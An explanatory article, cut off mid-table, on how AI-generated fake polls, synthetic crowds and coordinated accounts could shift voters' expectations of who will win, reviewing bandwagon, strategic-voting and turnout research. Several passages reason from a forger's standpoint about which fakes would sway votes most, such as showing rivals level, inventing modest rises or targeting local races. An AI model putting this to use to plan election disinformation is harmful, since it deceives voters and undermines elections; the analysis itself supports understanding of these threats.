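# Faking electoral momentum with AI: false polls, false crowds and false expectations of who will win

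## What faked electoral momentum is and why beliefs about the winner matter

Faked electoral momentum is the use of false evidence to change what voters believe about who is winning an election. The evidence may be a poll whose publisher interviewed nobody, a picture showing a full hall at a rally that did not fill it, or a few thousand social media accounts controlled by one person. Campaigns and their helpers could fake all of these before AI, but doing so took time, staff or money. Generative AI, software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images, sound or video and produces new material of the same kind, has reduced how much of these they need.

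Faked electoral momentum is meant to change a voter's electoral expectation, the belief about who will win, while an ordinary campaign message is meant to change the voter's preference about who should win. Suppose a voter prefers the sitting mayor to a challenger. An advertisement about the challenger's plan for cheaper buses may persuade the voter that she would do the job better. An invented poll that puts her twelve points ahead gives the voter no reason to like her more, but it may convince the voter that she will win. Survey researchers measure preference and expectation with separate questions ("Who will you vote for?" and "Who do you think will win?"), and plenty of people name a different candidate in each answer.

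Perceived momentum is a wider term for what people believe about which candidate is ahead or gaining, whether or not it is true. A candidate can have it without being the favourite. Fisher, Fieldhouse and Cutts (2024), in *Innocent Bystanders or the Forgotten Actors*, define campaign momentum as the total change across all voters in the perceived probability that a candidate will win. They distinguish it from the bandwagon effect, a shift of votes towards a candidate because that candidate appears to be leading or gaining. A voter may notice that a candidate is rising and vote exactly as before, and someone abroad who has no vote can still perceive momentum in the race. The underdog effect is the opposite shift, towards a candidate who appears to be behind.

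Most research on AI and political opinion studies whether AI changes people's preferences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. A false poll contains no argument and needs no conversation, so neither experiment measures its effect.

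### The signals people use to judge who is ahead

Nobody can see other people's ballots before the count, so voters rely on signals to judge who is likely to win. Fisher and colleagues cite the British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, in which people explained why they thought a party would do well or badly locally. They mentioned past results, conversations with others, media coverage, the parties' campaigns and opinion polls. Online popularity, betting odds and news that a candidate has dropped out can also serve as signals. All of these signals can be faked, though AI is more useful for faking some than others.

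Polls are the most explicit of the signals. A pollster estimates the opinions of a large population from the answers of a small sample, usually one or two thousand people. Another sample would have given slightly different figures, so pollsters publish a margin of error. For a random sample of 1,067 people, the margin is about three percentage points at 95% confidence, meaning that if the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in every 100 would give a figure within three points of the true share. A reported 49% is therefore compatible with anything from 46% to 52%, and the margin on the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide as the margin on either one's share. The margin covers only random sampling error, not errors from badly worded questions, people who refuse to answer, or voters who change their minds.

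*Momentum in the polls raises electoral expectations* (Barnfield, 2023) reports six survey experiments in Britain, with more than 14,000 participants, that compared parties that had grown to a given share of the vote with parties at the same share and no sign of growth. People expected more of the party that had grown, even when the growth was well within the margin of error, and even when the other party had polled at the higher figure all along. Statistically, they should have expected more of the steady party, since two polls at 40% are better evidence of 40% support than a 37% followed by a 40%. Barnfield suggests one reason is that people believe others jump on bandwagons, though they deny doing so themselves, and therefore expect any rise to lead to further gains. An invented rise of three points is much harder to contradict than an invented lead of twenty, and it may still raise expectations.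 However, the experiments measured expectations, and higher expectations do not necessarily lead to more votes.

False polling figures come in three kinds that are worth keeping apart:

- An invented poll consists of published figures for which nobody interviewed anyone or ran any simulation. Making up the numbers was always free. A language model cheapens the surroundings: the report, the breakdowns by age and district, the pollster's website.
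- An artificial respondent is an AI program that answers a real survey while posing as a person. Here the pollster may be honest and the data corrupt.
- A simulated poll, also called silicon sampling, consists of figures that someone produced by asking a language model to answer as if it were a sample of voters. It becomes a deception when the publisher passes it off as interviews.

Invented polls have already reached real campaigns. Axios reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America* that Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass, in a post she later deleted, cited a poll from a bogus firm named Median Strategies as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum".

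Voters also judge a party's chances by its crowds and visible supporters, though these are a vaguer signal. Fisher and colleagues argue that people assume parties are rational and campaign hardest where they can win, so a street full of posters suggests a contender. They quote a practical guide for campaigners, which advises that "posters make you look like a winner". The British slogan "Liberal Democrats Winning Here" appears on boards in places where past results make a Liberal Democrat win unlikely. In survey data from three British general elections, Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence that local campaigning raised a party's perceived chances. Displaying a real poster requires a willing householder, but a campaign can use AI to fill a picture of a square with people, or to create a synthetic voter, without anyone turning up or agreeing to anything. A synthetic voter is an AI-generated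 person whom a campaign shows in an image or video as an ordinary supporter.

Online popularity is measured by counts of followers, likes, comments and shares. The traditional way to inflate these counts is with coordinated accounts, which are run together but pose as unconnected people. Running them used to take either many writers or a lot of repetition, and repetition makes the accounts easier to detect. A language model can write a different comment for every account, in the audience's own language. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how people used generative AI in politics in Taiwan and India, attributes the main risk to this kind of efficiency (lower detectability, more languages, several media at once) rather than to photographic realism. Fake popularity can also become real. Axios describes marketers who pay networks of accounts to create enough buzz around songs and films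 that recommendation algorithms pick them up and real people take notice.

Betting odds come increasingly from prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one dollar if a candidate wins and trades at 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. AI is less directly useful for manipulating these odds, because moving the price takes money, but it makes it cheaper to produce a false poll or recording that might lead other traders to move the price. The markets also create a financial motive for planting false news, since whoever plants it can trade on it first.

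News that a candidate has withdrawn cuts their viability, or perceived chance of winning, to zero and leaves their supporters looking for someone else. Forging such news once required an impersonator or a plausible press release. Software can now clone a politician's voice from public recordings, and hours of these exist for every prominent politician.

### From expectation to behaviour

In 1988 George Bush, then vice-president, pulled away from his rivals for the Republican presidential nomination. Kenney and Rice, in *The Psychology of Political Momentum*, used a survey that had followed voters through that campaign to study why people came over to him. Some got caught up in the excitement and followed uncritically, and others liked backing the favourite. Some preferred another candidate but switched reluctantly because they thought Bush had the nomination locked up, and others decided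 that he had the best chance of beating the Democrats in November. A fake lead would produce the same mix of reactions, and could provoke some that hurt the candidate it was meant to help.

Strategic voting, the most calculated of these responses, means voting for a less preferred candidate because one's first choice seems unable to win. It matters most in single-round elections with three or more candidates, where a vote for whoever is in third place looks wasted. A fake poll that moves a candidate from third place to a clear second can therefore draw votes from supporters of a similar candidate, who now appears to be third. The poll can even show the candidate losing, as long as it makes them look like the one who could still win.

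A fake lead, however, can backfire through strategic voting. Suppose A has 40%, B has 32% and C has 28%, and the supporters of B and C all dislike A. An invented poll that shows A far in front, with B as the only serious challenger, gives C's supporters a reason to switch to B, and B overtakes A if more than 8 of C's 28 points move. A forger working for A would do better to publish a poll that shows B and C level, so that their supporters cannot tell which of the two to unite behind. The effect of strategic voting therefore depends on how the fake poll ranks all the candidates, and the voters who switch are mostly supporters of candidates who seem to have no chance.

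Pons, Granzier and Tricaud (2023), in *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects*, tried to separate this sort of coordination from other reactions to a ranking. They studied two-round elections, in which the first round publicly ranks the candidates. A higher first-round rank helped candidates most when their rivals shared their political orientation, as one would expect if voters and parties were coordinating. But it still helped considerably when only two candidates reached the second round. Voters in a two-candidate race have no tactical reason to desert their preferred candidate, so something besides strategy must explain the effect there.

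One possible explanation for the bandwagon effect is that voters who know little about the contenders assume other people have looked into the matter, and infer that a candidate with wide support is probably the better one. If so, the effect should be strongest among people who know little about politics and in contests where the party label gives no guidance, such as primaries. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, found support for the prediction about political knowledge. About a month before the 2019 Polish parliamentary election, they asked voters which party they intended to support and gave them questionnaires on their motives and a 16-question quiz on Polish politics. After the election, they asked how the voters had voted. Among the 1,007 people in the final sample, a low quiz score was the best predictor of a move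 from a trailing party to a leading one. The researchers then manipulated expertise in simulated US and EU elections, and low expertise again increased the bandwagon effect. They describe the process as a rather mindless rule of thumb that the majority is usually right.

An experiment during the 1992 Democratic primaries suggests that some voters respond more thoughtfully. In *Mechanisms of Momentum*, the political scientist Diana Mutz reported that news of mass support for a candidate led moderately involved voters to consider the possible reasons for supporting or opposing that candidate. If this is how it works, a fake lead could hurt a candidate with obvious weaknesses by making people think about them. The two findings can both hold because the first concerns voters who know very little, while this one concerns voters who know enough to have reasons to consider.

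The word "bandwagon" suggests that people want to be on the winning side, but the evidence for this motive is mixed. It fits the Bush supporters who liked the feeling of backing the favourite. It also fits a survey experiment by Besco (2016) on a national sample of Americans, in which partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind. Those who often talked about their vote with others reacted most strongly, and people who will have to defend a choice in conversation have more reason to avoid an embarrassing one. However, Lammers and colleagues measured the need to belong directly in their Polish study and concluded that it did not explain the shift to leading parties. Where the motive does operate, it pushes voters towards the candidate falsely shown as leading, and it should have the most effect on voters who have weak political attachments and often discuss their vote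 with friends.

Sympathy for the underdog pushes the other way. In the Polish study, the voters most likely to leave a leading party for a trailing one were those who cared most about equal outcomes, and the underdog effect grew when the researchers drew attention to fairness in their simulated elections. A fake lead can therefore lose the supposed leader votes among people who had intended to support that leader but now think the contest is lopsided. A forger could in principle exploit this by inventing a deficit for the favoured candidate, but that would be risky because the supporting evidence is "rather weak", according to Schmitt-Beck (2016) in *Underdog Effect*, an encyclopedia entry. Such verdicts are hard to interpret because, as Lammers and colleagues point out, bandwagon and underdog shifts cancel in the totals, so an election in which many people reacted to a poll in opposite directions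 looks the same as one in which nobody reacted.

Finally, beliefs about the winner can affect turnout. Voting takes time, and some people bother only if they think the result is in doubt. *On public Opinion Polls*, a study that combines laboratory experiments with election data, starts from the observation that a poll showing an evenly split electorate can change voters' beliefs about their chance of casting the deciding vote, and hence turnout. A fake landslide should keep people at home. It may discourage the trailing candidate's supporters, who see no hope, or make the leader's supporters complacent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a simple formula for the effect of complacency. If *q* is the published probability that a candidate will win and *p* is the real one, the real one moves to *w* × 0.5 + (1 − *w*) × *p*, where the weight *w* = 4(*q* − 0.5)²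 is 0 for an even forecast and 1 for a certain one. Under this formula, a forecast of 95% reduces a candidate's real chance from 60% to about 52%. The formula is an assumption about complacent voters and nobody has fitted it to an election, but it shows how an exaggerated lead could shrink the real one.

### Simon's analysis of a forecast that changes its own result

If voters react to a forecast, publishing it could make it wrong. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not be right, because any forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome it described. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, answered the same worry for elections in a 1954 paper on bandwagon and underdog effects. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a parallel argument about prices that year. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and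 Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets out the reasoning using only school mathematics.

Call the published share of the vote *P*, and the share that the candidate actually gets once voters have seen it *R(P)*. Both lie between 0 and 100. The forecaster wants a value of *P* for which *R(P)* = *P*, that is, a forecast that comes true after publication. Draw a square with the published share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, and add the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two are equal. The curve *R* starts somewhere on the left edge, which lies on or above the diagonal, and finishes somewhere on the right edge, which lies on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it has to meet the diagonal at some point, and that point is a forecast that comes true. The one condition is continuity: a small change in the published figure must never make the result jump.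 (A candidate who quits on seeing a poll below 10% would break it.)

Simon was concerned with honest forecasters, but the curve *R* describes what happens after false forecasts as well. The simplest version is a straight line:

actual share = *s* + *b*(*P* − 50)

Here *s* is the share the candidate would get if polls had no effect, and *b* is the number of points of real vote the candidate gains for each point by which the published share exceeds 50. Suppose *s* is 49, so the candidate is narrowly losing a two-way race, and *b* is 0.05. If an invented poll puts the candidate on 60, the real share becomes 49 + 0.05 × 10 = 49.5. An accurate poll has to allow for its own effect, so the share it publishes, *P*, must satisfy *P* = 49 + 0.05(*P* − 50), which gives about 48.95. The fake poll therefore gains the candidate a little over half a point compared with an accurate one, but the candidate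 still loses.

If the published figure is 60, *b* must be at least 0.1 for the result to reach 50. The table gives the results for other values of *b*, all assumed for this example.

| *b* | Result after an accurate poll | Result after a false poll of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (underdog effect dominates) | 49.05 | 48.50 |
| 0 (no effect) | 49.00 | 49.00 |
| 0.05 | 48.95 | 49.50 |
| 0.10 | 48.89 | 50.00 |
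| 0.20 | 48.75 | 51.00 |

The gain from a false poll is *b* times the gap between the false figure and the accurate one, so a forger can make up for a small *b* by exaggerating more, up to the point where people stop believing the figure. For the published 60 to come true in full, *b* would have to be 1.1, meaning that support would rise by 1.1 points for every point of exaggeration. A fake poll can therefore change a close result even if it is far off as a forecast, and a large polling miss is not evidence that the poll had no effect.

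The example also assumes that voters see only one poll. If they see nine honest polls at 49 and one invented poll at 60, the average is 50.1. With *b* at 0.05, the candidate then gets just over 49.0, so the fake poll adds about a twentieth of a point. A fake poll can have a much larger effect in a primary or a local race that few pollsters cover.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, finds a weakness in the classical argument. Forecasters can find the forecast that comes true only if they know the whole curve *R*, including how far the public will believe them, and they generally do not. Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. With a significant share of hermits, a forecaster who can privately work out what will happen can also publish a correct forecast.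 If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can make itself true, and the only obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. Real electorates are mixed, and a great many people will vote as they always have. Still, the model identifies credibility as what a forger needs most, which explains why someone would build a respectable-looking polling firm around invented figures.

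### From fake to vote

The single number *b* covers a sequence of separate events: someone makes a fake, voters see it, they believe it, it changes whom they expect to win, and that expectation changes whether they vote or for whom. The sequence can stop at any step, and evidence about one step is poor evidence about the next.

A view count, for instance, is evidence that people saw a fake, but not that they believed it. Belief depends partly on what else people know. Barnfield cites a study of the 1988 US presidential election in which 95% of voters knew who was leading, and an invented poll is unlikely to mislead many people when real ones are so familiar. Belief also depends on preference, since voters tend to overrate their own party's chances and may be more willing to accept a fake that favours it. Provenance signals, which are watermarks or signed records showing how an image, video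 or sound was made, are meant to stop people who see a fake from believing it. Widespread faking can also distort beliefs even if nobody believes any particular fake, because politicians can then dismiss real evidence, such as a photograph of an opponent's large crowd, as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Believing a fake may change nothing if the voter already expected that candidate to win. A voter whose expectation does change may still vote as before, which is why Fisher and colleagues distinguish momentum from the bandwagon effect.

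The effect can shrink quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. In an electorate of a million, a candidate is losing by 49 to 51, a gap of 20,000 votes. A fake poll reaches 200,000 people, and half of them believe it. One in five of the believers (20,000 people) changes their mind about who will win, and one in twenty of those switches to the candidate whom the fake poll puts ahead. That is 1,000 votes, and since each comes from the rival, the gap closes by 2,000. In Simon's terms, an 11-point distortion has raised the candidate's share by a tenth of a point, so *b* is about 0.009. Doubling the proportion at each of the four steps would make the gain sixteen times as large, enough to reverse the result.

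A fake can also work by fooling people who aren't voters. A donor who thinks a candidate is finished may stop giving, and an editor who thinks so may stop sending reporters. The candidate may then lose support among voters who never saw the fake.

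## Effects of expected results on vote choice

Candidates who lead in the polls usually win, but this is not evidence that the polls helped them, because whatever made them popular with the people polled also appeals to other voters. To isolate the effect of a poll, researchers need two similar groups of voters, only one of which sees it. *Can Biased Polls Distort Electoral Results?*, by Boukouras, Jennings and colleagues, points out that running such a test with misleading polls in a real election would be unethical. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys, in which participants read a poll and say how they would vote, and from small elections in laboratories. A few researchers have also studied cases in which some voters, by accident, had information that others lacked.

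### Experiments with false or selected polls

*Effects of poll reports on voter preferences* (Mehrabian, 1998) describes an experiment that came close to testing fake polls in a live contest. In the four days before the first major Republican primary of 1996, registered Republicans saw bogus poll figures showing Bob Dole either leading or trailing Steve Forbes. They then voted for Dole, Forbes or neither. Those who had seen Dole ahead were significantly more likely to choose him.

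The poll explained 6% of the variance in voters' choices. In a straight choice between two equally popular candidates, that corresponds to a gap of about 24 points between voters shown a false lead for a candidate and those shown a false deficit (the square root of 0.06 is about 0.24). This is only a rough guide, because Mehrabian's voters had a third option. The gain from a false lead over seeing no poll would be smaller.

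In a second study, Mehrabian gave people bogus polls on two issues that affected them personally. The polls changed votes on the issue where opinions were moderately strong, but not on the one where they were very strong. Fake polls are therefore well suited to primaries, where both candidates belong to the voter's own party and few people feel very strongly about choosing between them.

In *Results and Interpretation of a Study of Effects of Poll Reports*, Mehrabian also argues that frequent polls could make a small lead snowball, as each poll wins the leader more votes and the next one reports a larger lead. He warns that political organisations could exploit this by sponsoring slanted polls. The simple line from Simon's analysis suggests that the snowball would normally stop almost at once. If *b* is 0.05, a poll that overstates a candidate's support by 10 points adds half a point of real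 support. An honest poll that then includes this half point adds another 0.025 points, and the next adds about 0.001. Support would grow without limit only if each extra point in a poll produced at least one point of real votes. But a forger who publishes a new false poll every week does not need the snowball, because each poll can exaggerate the candidate's support again.

In a Danish experiment, voters read something closer to what a forger would publish today. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, randomly assigned 3,011 members of an online panel to five groups. Four groups each read a different invented newspaper article about a poll, and the fifth read nothing. Two of the articles reported that the Social Democrats, who really stood at about 21%, had gained or lost five points, and the other two that the Conservatives, at about 4%,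 had gained or lost two. Each article included a graph and vague remarks by a political science professor, and four political journalists had checked that it looked realistic. Participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before saying how they would vote if there were an election the next day.

For both parties, people who read about a gain were more likely to intend to vote for the party than people who read about a loss. The evidence is weaker for the comparison with people who read nothing, which would matter more to a forger. In that comparison, the benefit of a rising poll was statistically significant by the usual standard only when the researchers pooled the two parties, and a falling poll had no clear effect. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that false gains work better than false losses. The researchers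 presented the poll, the graph and the professor's remarks together because voters usually see polls that way, so the experiment cannot show what effect the figures alone would have had.

None of the poll figures in the experiments by Boukouras and colleagues were invented. They ran elections with 375 British students in groups of 15, and each group voted in 15 elections after three practice rounds. The candidates, J and K, held fixed positions on a left-right scale and had a "quality" between 1 and 120 that changed every round. Voters earned more if the winner was of high quality and close to their own position. Seven of the 15 voters knew both candidates' quality, and the other eight had to infer it from five small polls. For example, if voters on J's side of the scale told pollsters they would choose K, K was probably much the better candidate.

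Voters in the comparison sessions saw either all five polls or two chosen at random, while those in the other sessions saw only the two polls most favorable to K.

| Experiment | What the comparison group saw | Did voters know how the two polls had been selected? | Gain in K's vote share | Elections won by K, comparison group and selected polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five polls | No | 16 points | 60% and 80% |
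| 2 | Two random polls | No | 8.6 points | 62% and 73% |
| 3 | All five polls | Yes | 6.1 points | 57% and 64% |

The third experiment is the most relevant to whether a warning can neutralise a slanted poll. Voters knew that they were seeing K's two best results, and they allowed for this, but not enough. The selected polls gave K an average of 74.5%, and voters expected K to get 68.7%. In the comparison sessions, where voters saw every poll, the average was 59.7%. Warned voters therefore discounted only about 6 of the roughly 15 points that the selection had added to K's support. Some of the researchers' colleagues had predicted a backlash against K once voters knew about the bias, but there was none. The rise in K's votes was statistically significant, but the rise in the number of elections K won was not.

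The warning did clearly affect the seven voters who already knew both candidates' quality. They could work out which candidate would earn them more, so any vote for K against their own interest seems to reflect a wish to be on the winning side. In the first experiment, such votes rose from 8.6% of these voters' decisions to 19.8% when they saw the selected polls. In the third, they rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%. So most of K's remaining gain must have come from the voters who needed the polls to judge the candidates.

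Unlike these students, real voters have party loyalties and other sources of information, so the effect of a slanted poll in a real election should be smaller than 6 to 16 points. But every figure the students saw was accurate, so a campaign can mislead people without inventing anything, by publishing only its best polls.

### Growth and position in the polls

A much larger experiment in the Netherlands suggests that the Danish articles may have had an effect because they all reported a change in support. In *Off the Fence, onto the Bandwagon?*, Van Der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering (2016) showed real results from the previous weeks' polls to a diverse sample of 23,421 people. The results alone did not change how people intended to vote. When the researchers emphasised that a party had been growing, its support rose, though they call the effect "subtle".

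This fits Barnfield's finding that growth in support raises expectations. It also fits a comparison in Barnfield's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London. *The Bandwagon Effect* reports that people who saw polls suggesting Labour's support was growing in the 2017 British general election became more likely to vote Labour, but people who saw polls suggesting Joe Biden was ahead in their state in 2020 became less likely to vote for him. Complacency and sympathy for the underdog are both possible reasons. In either case, an invented lead could have lost Biden votes.

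In the paper on expectations, Barnfield uses Labour's campaign as an example of how hard it is to establish what momentum causes without an experiment. The campaign was increasingly popular, which could have produced both the better polls and the extra votes. The same problem affects the American election of 1948, in which Harry Truman beat Thomas Dewey, who had led in the polls throughout. The Conversation's *Could Labour's massive poll lead affect as well as reflect how it performs at the election?* recounts that some people take this as evidence that momentum wins votes, because Truman had halved Dewey's lead by two weeks before the election, but he may have been winning people over for other reasons.

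If growth in the polls matters more than position, a false report that a minor candidate has risen from 6% to 9% may sway more voters than an invented lead. It is also easier to believe, and the forger can take the earlier figure from a genuine poll.

### Evidence from real elections

Researchers cannot assign polls at random in a real campaign, but they can check whether voters follow the polls from one day to the next. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022) matched 7,068 telephone interviews from the last 55 days of the 2021 German federal election campaign to the polls published the day before each interview. They found no sign that voters followed the polls for five of the six parties in parliament. The exception was the Social Democrats, who had moved ahead of the Christian Democrats for the first time in almost 15 years and went on to win. The researchers think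 polls may have contributed to their success.

The German result is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. With 130 interviews a day, the margin of error for a party on 20% is about seven points, much more than polls usually move in a day. The Social Democrats' result could also be explained by an event that raised their standing in both the polls and the interviews. Unkelbach and colleagues consider this unlikely because the institutes collected their data over several days before publication, but a steady improvement in the party's campaign would be harder to rule out.

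According to Unkelbach and colleagues, most of the evidence for bandwagon effects comes from presidential primaries in the United States. States vote on different dates, so people in later states know who has won the earlier ones. Barnfield notes that voters see the winner of a recent primary as more viable, even if another candidate has won more states. The work he cites for a link between expectations and votes includes a 1985 study of nominating campaigns by the political scientist Larry Bartels. However, a win in an early state also brings donations and news coverage, may drive rivals out of the race, and shows later voters that many people who looked closely at the candidate were impressed. These effects are hard to separate in studies of primaries, and a fake poll would reproduce only some of them.

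An accident in Peru has since provided a cleaner comparison. On Sunday 12 April 2026, during the first round of the presidential election, voting materials failed to reach 13 polling centres in southern Lima, so the 55,261 people registered there had to vote on Monday. By then two polling firms had published election-night estimates, and officials had begun to release results. Peruvian media had been barred from publishing polls of voting intention since 6 April, so the estimates were the first new figures in about a week.

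Datum and Ipsos both put Keiko Fujimori first, with about 16.5%. The top two candidates advance to a runoff, and the firms disagreed about who would join her. Datum put Rafael López Aliaga second with 12.8%, while Ipsos put Roberto Sánchez second with 12.1%. Datum put Jorge Nieto third, and Ipsos put him fifth.

Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra (2026), in *Information and voting*, compared the 13 centres that voted on Monday with 39 Sunday centres in the same part of the city, matched on past votes, age, education and other characteristics. As a share of everyone registered, Nieto's vote was 11.2 points higher in the Monday centres, López Aliaga's 3.9 points higher and Sánchez's 1.2 points higher. Fujimori's gain of 0.8 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Carlos Álvarez lost 4.4 points and Alfonso López Chau 2.9; both had been on 7% to 9% in the estimates. Ricardo Belmont lost 2.8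 points, and the minor parties together lost 9.9.

This looks much more like strategic voting than a bandwagon effect. The front-runner gained almost nothing, while votes moved from candidates who seemed to have little chance to those still in contention. But nobody could have predicted the individual gains from the rankings, since the man who gained most was the one neither firm had placed second. Belmont lost votes even though Ipsos had put him third, possibly because the press had reported that he had health problems and had not turned up to vote.

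Gallardo and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to show how news could have this effect. Suppose two candidates, A and B, are competing for the second place in a runoff, and a voter thinks A has a 25% chance of getting it. News then arrives that is nine times as likely to appear if A is going to qualify as if B is. The odds on A rise from 1:3 to 9:3, a 75% chance. If the voter likes both candidates equally and wants to back one who can qualify, the vote for president moves from B to A. The voter still prefers B's party for Congress and keeps voting for it there. In Lima, the parties' votes for Congress moved in the same direction as their votes for president, but by less.

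The arithmetic is the same for a fake poll, as long as the voter trusts it. A voter who thinks the publisher would have printed the same figures whoever was ahead should leave the odds at 1 to 3. The Lima voters had good reason to trust what they read, which came from the country's two leading polling firms on election night, so their reaction is close to the largest a forger could expect.

It is also uncertain how much of the reaction was to the polls. Nobody recorded which voters had seen the estimates, the official results or other news overnight. Voting on a Monday also took up some people's working time, and officials had announced exemptions from the fine for not voting, so the people who voted may have differed from those who would have voted on Sunday. Gallardo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. They also cannot rule out unmeasured differences between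 the two sets of centres.

### Why the findings conflict

When an election has more than two candidates, polls can also change votes by helping voters coordinate against a candidate they dislike. Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, held laboratory elections in which a majority of voters were split between two similar candidates and a large minority backed a third, whom the majority disliked. If everyone had voted for their favourite, the third candidate would have won. That candidate won significantly less often when there were polls before the vote, because the majority could see from them which of the other two to unite behind. The winner was usually whichever of those two was listed first on the poll and the ballot paper, so the majority seems to have used even an arbitrary cue to coordinate.

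In a country with proportional representation, it is not obvious who is winning. Unkelbach and colleagues list several ways in which a party can appear successful: it can beat expectations, take the most seats, clear the minimum share of votes needed to enter parliament, or look certain to join a coalition government. The same poll may make different parties look like winners in different ways. A study that tests only whether people move toward the largest party will miss any shift toward parties that appear successful in other ways.

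Party loyalty also limits the effect, as Mehrabian's experiment on strong opinions suggests. Loyal voters can still be swayed, since American partisans in Besco's study were less willing to back a candidate who was far behind. But in most general elections the gap is narrower, and loyal supporters have little reason to leave. In a primary, every candidate has the same party label, so party loyalty gives voters no reason to prefer one over another.

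Researchers have had less success in identifying who follows polls. Unkelbach and colleagues expected voters of lower social class to follow them more, because people of lower social class had been more likely to copy others' choices in consumer experiments. They found no such difference. The Danish researchers found no difference by age, sex or education, while Mehrabian had found women more susceptible than men. Van Der Meer and colleagues found that undecided people were no more affected than anyone else. Across three studies with 1,424 participants, Lammers and colleagues did find that people who knew little about politics were more likely to move to the leading party. This is compatible with the findings on education and indecision, since a person can be well educated and know little about politics, or know a lot and be undecided. But these studies offer little help to a forger who wants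 to target the most susceptible voters by age or income.

Another reason for the disagreement is that many of the studies were too small. For a party on 21%, researchers need about 6,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point shift. The Danish experiment had about 600 in each group, while the Dutch one, with more than 23,000 in total, came much closer. Experiments that are too small usually miss the effect, and those that detect one tend to exaggerate it. The method of analysis also matters. Unkelbach and colleagues describe two analyses of survey data from the 2005 German election, one of which found that polls had influenced votes. The other used a different statistical model and a different selection of polls, and found no influence on which party people intended to vote for.

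Reviewers disagree about how to summarise the evidence. Dahlgaard and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-study by Hardmeier and write that earlier research generally points towards a bandwagon effect, while Barnfield cites the same study for the view that the evidence is limited. Barnfield also cites *The Power of Polls?* (Roy, Singh and Fournier, 2021), which reports ten experiments in six countries that gave polls to a random selection of participants in simulated campaigns.

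There is much more agreement that polls and forecasts change what people expect than that they change how people vote. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues found that real forecasts of the 2022 French presidential election changed people's expectations. Boukouras and colleagues report that earlier experiments with manipulated polls also changed people's beliefs, but had at most a moderate effect on their behaviour.

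### How many votes a false poll could move

No published experiment measures how many votes an invented poll would move in a real election, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that 20% of voters see the poll and half of them believe it, as in the earlier example of a million voters, but that the candidate's share among believers now rises by two points, after subtracting any voters who move the other way. The candidate's overall share then rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 points, or 200 votes for every 100,000 cast.

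The next table repeats the calculation for a less favourable and a more favourable case. All the inputs are assumptions. The six points in the last row are roughly what K gained in the laboratory when voters knew how the polls had been selected.

| Assumed race | Voters who see the poll | Of these, believe it | Net shift among believers | Change in the candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National election with many honest polls | 5% | 25% | 1 point | 0.01 points |
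| Middle case | 20% | 50% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Primary or local race with few other polls | 40% | 60% | 6 points | 1.4 points |

In the middle case, the gap between two candidates closes by at most 0.4 points. Few national elections are that close. A small council election might be, since 0.2 points of 3,000 votes is six votes. In an election that size, 20% of the voters could easily see a fake posted in one online neighbourhood group.

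Small shifts matter more in crowded first rounds, because a candidate may need only to edge past a rival for second place. In the Ipsos estimate for Peru, 0.3 points separated second from third and 1.4 points separated second from fifth. Minimum thresholds also make small shifts matter. To win seats in either chamber of Peru's Congress, a party needs at least 5% of the national vote for that chamber, among other conditions, so 0.2 points could decide whether a party on 4.9% gets any seats. The net shift among believers could also be well above two points in races like these, because voters have a strategic reason to switch.

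An effect of 0.2 points would be very hard to detect afterwards. Among voters who had seen the poll, the shift would average one point. In a close two-way race, researchers would need to compare about 40,000 of these voters with 40,000 similar voters who had not seen the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

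## Effects of expected results on turnout

A false lead can change the result of an election without changing anyone's mind about the candidates, because it can change who votes. Suppose two candidates have 50,000 supporters each, and 60% of each side normally votes. If belief in an easy victory keeps 300 of one candidate's 30,000 voters at home, the other candidate wins by 300 votes.

Political scientists usually analyse the decision to vote with a model that Anthony Downs, an economist, published in 1957 and that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended in 1968. In the extended version, a person votes if

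*pB* + *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit to the voter if their preferred candidate wins, *D* is the satisfaction of voting, such as a sense of civic duty done, and *C* is the time and trouble it takes. In this model, a poll affects turnout mainly through *p*, because it doesn't change how long voting takes or how good a candidate's policies are.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

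One more vote decides a two-candidate election only if the other votes split evenly. Suppose *N* other people vote and each independently chooses the first candidate with probability *q*. The chance of an exact tie among them is approximately

*p* ≈ √(2/(π*N*)) × (4*q*(1 − *q*))^(*N*/2)

The square root is the chance of a tie when the race is even. It falls slowly as the electorate grows, halving when the number of voters quadruples. The expression 4*q*(1 − *q*) equals 1 in an even race and less than 1 in any other. When *N* is large, raising it to the power *N*/2 gives almost zero, even if it is only slightly below 1.

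The table shows the result for 100,000 other voters. It assumes that the person would value the preferred candidate's victory at $10,000.

| Expected result | Chance of casting the deciding vote (*p*) | Value of voting (*pB*) |
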